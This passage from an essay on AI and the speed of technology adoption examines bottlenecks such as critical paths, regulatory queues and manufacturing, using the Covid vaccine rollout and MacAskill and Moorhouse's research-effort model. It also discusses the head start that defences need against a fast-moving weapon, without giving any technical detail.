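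The result depends heavily on how much of the delay comes from learning and reorganisation. If they took ten of the 12 years, making them ten times faster would leave a delay of three years instead of 7.5. People who expect AI to spread like skilled labour have something like this mix in mind, while Narayanan and Kapoor's examples, such as air traffic control, are closer to the earlier one.

### Steps that overlap

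If all five steps could start on the same day, adoption would take three years even without AI, because the longest step takes three years. In practice, some steps have to wait for others. Suppose the firm needs permits before it can build, and has to learn the process before reorganising around it. Each of these two sequences takes five years. If they run at the same time, and public acceptance takes two years alongside them, adoption takes five years in total.

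AI that made learning and reorganisation ten times as fast would save no time here, because the firm would be ready after six months and then wait four and a half years for its factory. Doubling the speed of permits and construction as well would cut the total to two and a half years. Engineers call the longest chain of dependent steps the critical path, and only time saved on that path shortens the project.

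Firms often do things in sequence to avoid wasting money. Suppose a company could start selling a product two years earlier by building a $100 million factory while it is still testing the product. The product would earn $150 million a year, but has only a 40 percent chance of passing its tests. Building early would waste $60 million on average and gain $120 million, so the company should take the risk. If the chance were 20 percent, building early would waste $80 million on average and gain $60 million, so the company should wait. AI that could predict which products will pass would therefore let companies overlap more steps, even if the tests took as long as before.

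### How Covid vaccines arrived so quickly

Covid vaccines show how much time overlapping steps can save without advanced AI. A vaccine normally takes a decade or more to develop, according to *How manufacturing won or lost the COVID-19 vaccine race* (King, 2024), but the first messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines took 11 months. The dates below come from King, *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*, GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) and *Causes and costs of global COVID-19 vaccine inequity*.

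| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| By 12 January 2020 | Chinese authorities share the virus's genetic sequence |
| 13 January 2020 | Moderna and American government scientists settle the design of their vaccine |
| 16 March 2020 | The first volunteer receives it |
| 11 December 2020 | The American drug regulator authorises the Pfizer/BioNTech vaccine |
| 14 December 2020 | Vaccination outside trials begins in the United States |
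| 18 December 2020 | The regulator authorises Moderna's vaccine |
| End of January 2021 | Companies have released 63.7 million doses to the American government |
| End of 2021 | Manufacturers worldwide have made about 11 billion doses |
| July 2023 | 75 percent of people in high-income countries and 27 percent in low-income countries are fully vaccinated |

Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in about two days, so an AI that designed it instantly would have saved about two days out of 11 months. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) similarly argues that drug trials would still take years even if AI could design a perfect drug in seconds.

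Companies and governments saved most of the time in other ways:

- They overlapped the trials. Every company in the American programme that had begun its large final trial by January 2021 did so before finishing its first small one.
- They spent less time between trials. One company told GAO that it reviewed its data in three weeks, when it might normally have taken six months.
- They reused earlier evidence. Some companies relied partly on animal studies of other vaccines made by the same method.
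- They started large-scale production before they knew whether the vaccines worked. The American government had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020, which moved much of the financial risk from companies to taxpayers.
- Regulators reviewed data as it arrived and used their faster emergency procedure.

The pandemic itself also helped, because so many people were catching the virus that trials could quickly show whether the vaccine prevented illness.

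The rules of the trials made some of the waiting unavoidable. Volunteers received two doses three or four weeks apart, and researchers then followed them for a median of two months. Together these steps took about three months, which no amount of intelligence could have shortened without weakening the evidence. Official schedules added more delay. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, point out that a key meeting of the regulator's advisers took place almost a month after Pfizer announced its final trial results. One possible reason is that the regulator must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

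The COVID-19 mRNA vaccines took 11 months to develop, but a wholly new kind of vaccine would take longer. Companies had already worked on mRNA vaccines for up to two decades and had only recently learned how to keep the molecule stable and deliver it into cells. The case is therefore good evidence of how fast a new product can be developed with a familiar method and almost unlimited public money.

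Manufacturing then determined which vaccines mattered. Thirty-two had some form of authorisation by the end of 2021, but King judges that 27 of them had little effect on the pandemic. Pfizer had no time to develop larger machines for a crucial mixing step, so it ran many small ones side by side. Novavax had a vaccine candidate by April 2020 but had sold its only factory the year before. It had to teach its process to factories in several countries, and the purity of their output varied. Novavax announced 90 percent efficacy in June 2021, but American regulators did not clear the vaccine until July 2022.

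Oxford University's vaccine reached its first volunteer 104 days after the sequence came out, and researchers have since looked for ways to start production sooner. Joe, Segireddy and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerated and intensified manufacturing of an adenovirus‐vectored vaccine*, describe a process that they estimate could supply a trial within 60 days and release vaccine from large factories within 100. To save time, manufacturers would begin each stage before all the safety tests on the previous batch were complete, and destroy the product if a test failed. The researchers assume that factories, staff and materials are ready, and they tested the main production stages only in small vessels.

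### When many inventions arrive at once

The analysis so far has assumed that inventions don't compete for regulators and factories. If AI produced many inventions at once, some would have to wait. Suppose a regulator can decide 100 cases a year but receives 300. The backlog grows by 200 a year and reaches 400 after two years. A new case then waits four years for a decision, even though the regulator works as fast as before.

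AI could help the regulator as well as the inventors, but the wait would shrink only if decisions sped up more than applications did. If a regulator could decide 100 cases a year and 300 arrived, the backlog would be 400 after two years, and a new case would wait four years. Doubling both rates would double the backlog to 800 but leave the wait at four years. If AI instead raised the regulator's capacity from 100 to 300 after those two years, with 300 cases still arriving each year, the backlog would stay at 400 and a new case would wait 16 months.

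Vaccine makers ran short of factory space and supplies in 2020. Most vaccine factories were already busy before the pandemic. A manufacturer told the U.S. Government Accountability Office that it waited four to 12 weeks for supplies that used to ship within a week. Novavax lost its place at a Maryland factory because the government needed the plant for other vaccines. These shortages arose while companies were making only a few kinds of vaccine for one disease. A hundred new treatments for different diseases might use different supplies, but they would still compete for trial staff and factory inspectors.

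Queues for experiments could hold up inventions even earlier. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that fields will speed up at different rates, depending on how easily researchers can test the ideas AI generates. It suggests that experienced scientists could reduce laboratories' workload by discarding weak proposals and reordering the rest. This would help if they could recognise the weak ones. If a laboratory can run 100 experiments a year and AI proposes 10,000, even a scientist who correctly discards 95 percent would leave the laboratory with five years of work.

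The regulator could review applications by value instead of in order of arrival. If it reserved half of its 100 yearly decisions for the 50 most valuable applications, it would decide those almost at once, while the other 250 competed for the remaining 50 decisions. The average wait would stay the same, but the less valuable inventions would do the waiting.

### From first use to wide use

First use depends only on the fastest user. Suppose 1,000 firms could use an invention, and their adoption times are spread evenly from one month to ten years. First use comes after a month, but it takes nine years for 90 percent of firms to adopt. If AI helped only the fastest firm, first use would come sooner, but wide use would take almost as long as before.

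Vaccination shows the same gap between countries. Pesce, Feikin and colleagues (2025), in *Global disparities in the introduction, scale-up, and effectiveness evaluation of COVID-19 vaccines*, divided 203 countries and territories into four groups by income. Half of the richest group had begun vaccinating by 30 December 2020, and half of the poorest by 15 March 2021, only 75 days later. The groups then diverged:

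| | Richest quarter | Poorest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Median time from first vaccination to 40 percent coverage | 190 days | 450 days |
| Median time from first vaccination to 70 percent coverage | 268 days | 579 days |
| Share of countries with 40 percent coverage by the end of 2021 | 92 percent | 6 percent |

The medians include only countries that reached each level, so they understate the gap. Only 22 of the 50 poorest countries reached 40 percent in these data. Limited supply explains part of the gap, but the figures cannot separate its effect from those of weak health services or low demand.

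Wide use matters more than first use for most useful inventions, since a vaccine that reaches one clinic saves few lives, but a weapon may achieve its purpose the first time it is used. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a single release of an engineered pathogen could kill most people on Earth unless societies had prepared substantial defences. Someone planning such an attack needs no customers and would ignore the permits that delay a legitimate company. Making the weapon would still involve physical delays, but producing a small amount takes far less equipment than producing enough to supply a country.

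Protection against such a weapon usually has to be in wide use to work. MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples include stockpiles of protective equipment and lamps that disinfect indoor air with ultraviolet light. The head start that protection needs is therefore:

head start = time for the protection to reach wide use − time for the weapon to reach first use

The median times for Covid add up to about 18 months from the genetic sequence to 40 percent coverage in the richest countries, and about 29 months in the poorest countries that reached that level. If an attacker needed six months, work on a defence as fast as the Covid response would have to start a year before the attacker did to protect the rich countries, and almost two years before to protect the poor ones.

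### Software, materials and medicines

Different kinds of invention spend their time at different stages, so advanced AI would not shorten them all equally.

| Invention | Main wait before first use | Main wait between first and wide use | What AI could shorten most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software product | Testing, which can take hours | Large customers' approvals and reorganisation | Almost everything except decisions that people keep for themselves |
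| New material | Making and testing samples | Factories, certification and redesign of the products that use it | The search for the material and the redesign |
| Medical treatment | Trials and authorisation | Manufacture and delivery to patients | The design, and some of the trials |

Software spreads fastest because copies cost almost nothing. Even so, start-ups adopted Claude Code many months before large companies did, as Amodei told Patel. If the buyers were also AI-run firms, this gap could shrink to days for products whose adoption is easy to reverse.

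A new material could be used soon after it is invented but spread very slowly. If AI designed a lighter alloy, a laboratory might make a sample within weeks, and a maker of racing bicycles could use a small batch soon afterwards. An aircraft maker would need evidence that parts made from the alloy do not crack after years of use, and then a plant that could produce thousands of tonnes. Testing machines can simulate years of flights in months, and computer models could rule out many weak candidates before testing. But aircraft already in service would keep their old parts, so wide use would also depend on how soon airlines replaced those aircraft.

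For medicines, most of the wait comes before ordinary patients can get them. A volunteer can receive a treatment early, as happened with Moderna's vaccine after 63 days, but everyone else has to wait for the trials. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) lists the time biological processes take separately from the time universities, journals and regulators need to change their rules. AI might persuade regulators to accept a shorter trial, but it could not make a slow disease develop faster. An approved treatment can spread quickly if existing factories can make it. A pill that replaces another pill needs little more than a new prescription, whereas a treatment made from each patient's own cells needs specialised laboratories near many hospitals.

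### Can more thinking make up for slow experiments?

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced AI to fit a century of technological progress into a decade. In their basic model this requires about 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade. Their cautious forecast is that effort would grow ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers. To allow for laboratories and experiments, they use a formula of this form:

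research effort = (thinking)^0.7 × (physical work and equipment)^0.3

The exponent of 0.7 comes from the share of research spending that goes to labour. If thinking increased a thousandfold and laboratories did not grow, research effort would still increase 126-fold. The paper concludes that physical limits would slow progress but probably not prevent a century of progress in a decade.

Under this formula, enough thinking can always make up for a lack of experiments. In the 12-year example, by contrast, extra thinking saves nothing once learning and reorganisation take no time. Real research lies in between. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations and plan the rest far better. They also point out that average progress could be fast even if medicine and particle physics made none. That is a good reply about the number of inventions,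 but fast average progress does not shorten the wait for a particular drug.

They also consider a model in which extra researchers eventually run out of work they can do in parallel, an idea they credit to the economist Phil Trammell. In this model, ten million times as much effort raises the growth of technology about 13-fold, before allowing for new ideas getting harder to find. They concede that the case for a tenfold acceleration is then no longer clear.

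Evidence to settle this is scarce even for AI research, which needs few physical experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calculates that full automation could make AI progress ten times faster within about a year and a half if nothing else slowed it. But the paper finds no direct evidence on how much long training runs and other slow processes would limit this speedup.

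MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a lag of a few years after invention would postpone the fast decade without cancelling it. Suppose inventions start arriving ten times as fast in 2030 and each takes four years to reach wide use. Inventions from 2030 would be in wide use in 2034, and those from 2031 in 2035. People would have four years' warning, but from then on they would have to absorb ten years' worth of inventions every year.

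### Time to choose an order

Four years would be long enough to influence the order in which many inventions come into use. Regulators could rule on protective inventions first, and governments could pay to build some factories early, as the United States did for vaccines.

The interval would be less useful for decisions that need broad agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that new treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate, and that even superintelligence might not speed this up much. Leaders often serve terms of several years, so the people in office when the inventions appear may make most of the decisions. Officials would also need time to understand their options. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold acceleration to living through ordinary progress while awake only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

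Even a well-informed committee would have little time for each choice if many inventions appeared in a year. A committee that met on 200 days a year could spend more than six days on each of 30 important inventions. With 300, it would have about five hours for each, assuming eight-hour days. AI advisers could prepare summaries and identify the few inventions that needed real debate, but the committee would then depend on the advisers' judgement about which ones to leave out.

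People could not use the interval to control inventions they did not know about. A company or government that kept a discovery secret could start using it before anyone else began to discuss it. A country also could not impose on others the order it chose for its own market. Binder sees the same problem with national bans on robots.

Agreements may therefore be easier to reach before an invention exists. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that countries could agree not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System until they have used superintelligent advice to work out how to govern space. No country can send such probes yet, so none would have to give up an existing advantage. A similar agreement on a weapon would be harder to verify, because a laboratory is much easier to hide than a launch site.

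Developers can also influence the order by choosing what to invent first. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the present order of AI products is not inevitable, because much depends on which projects laboratories fund. A laboratory that used its first capable AI researchers to develop better disease detection could give that work a head start of months or years. But a competitor could spend the same months on something more profitable, and the head start would last only until another laboratory developed the dangerous technology.
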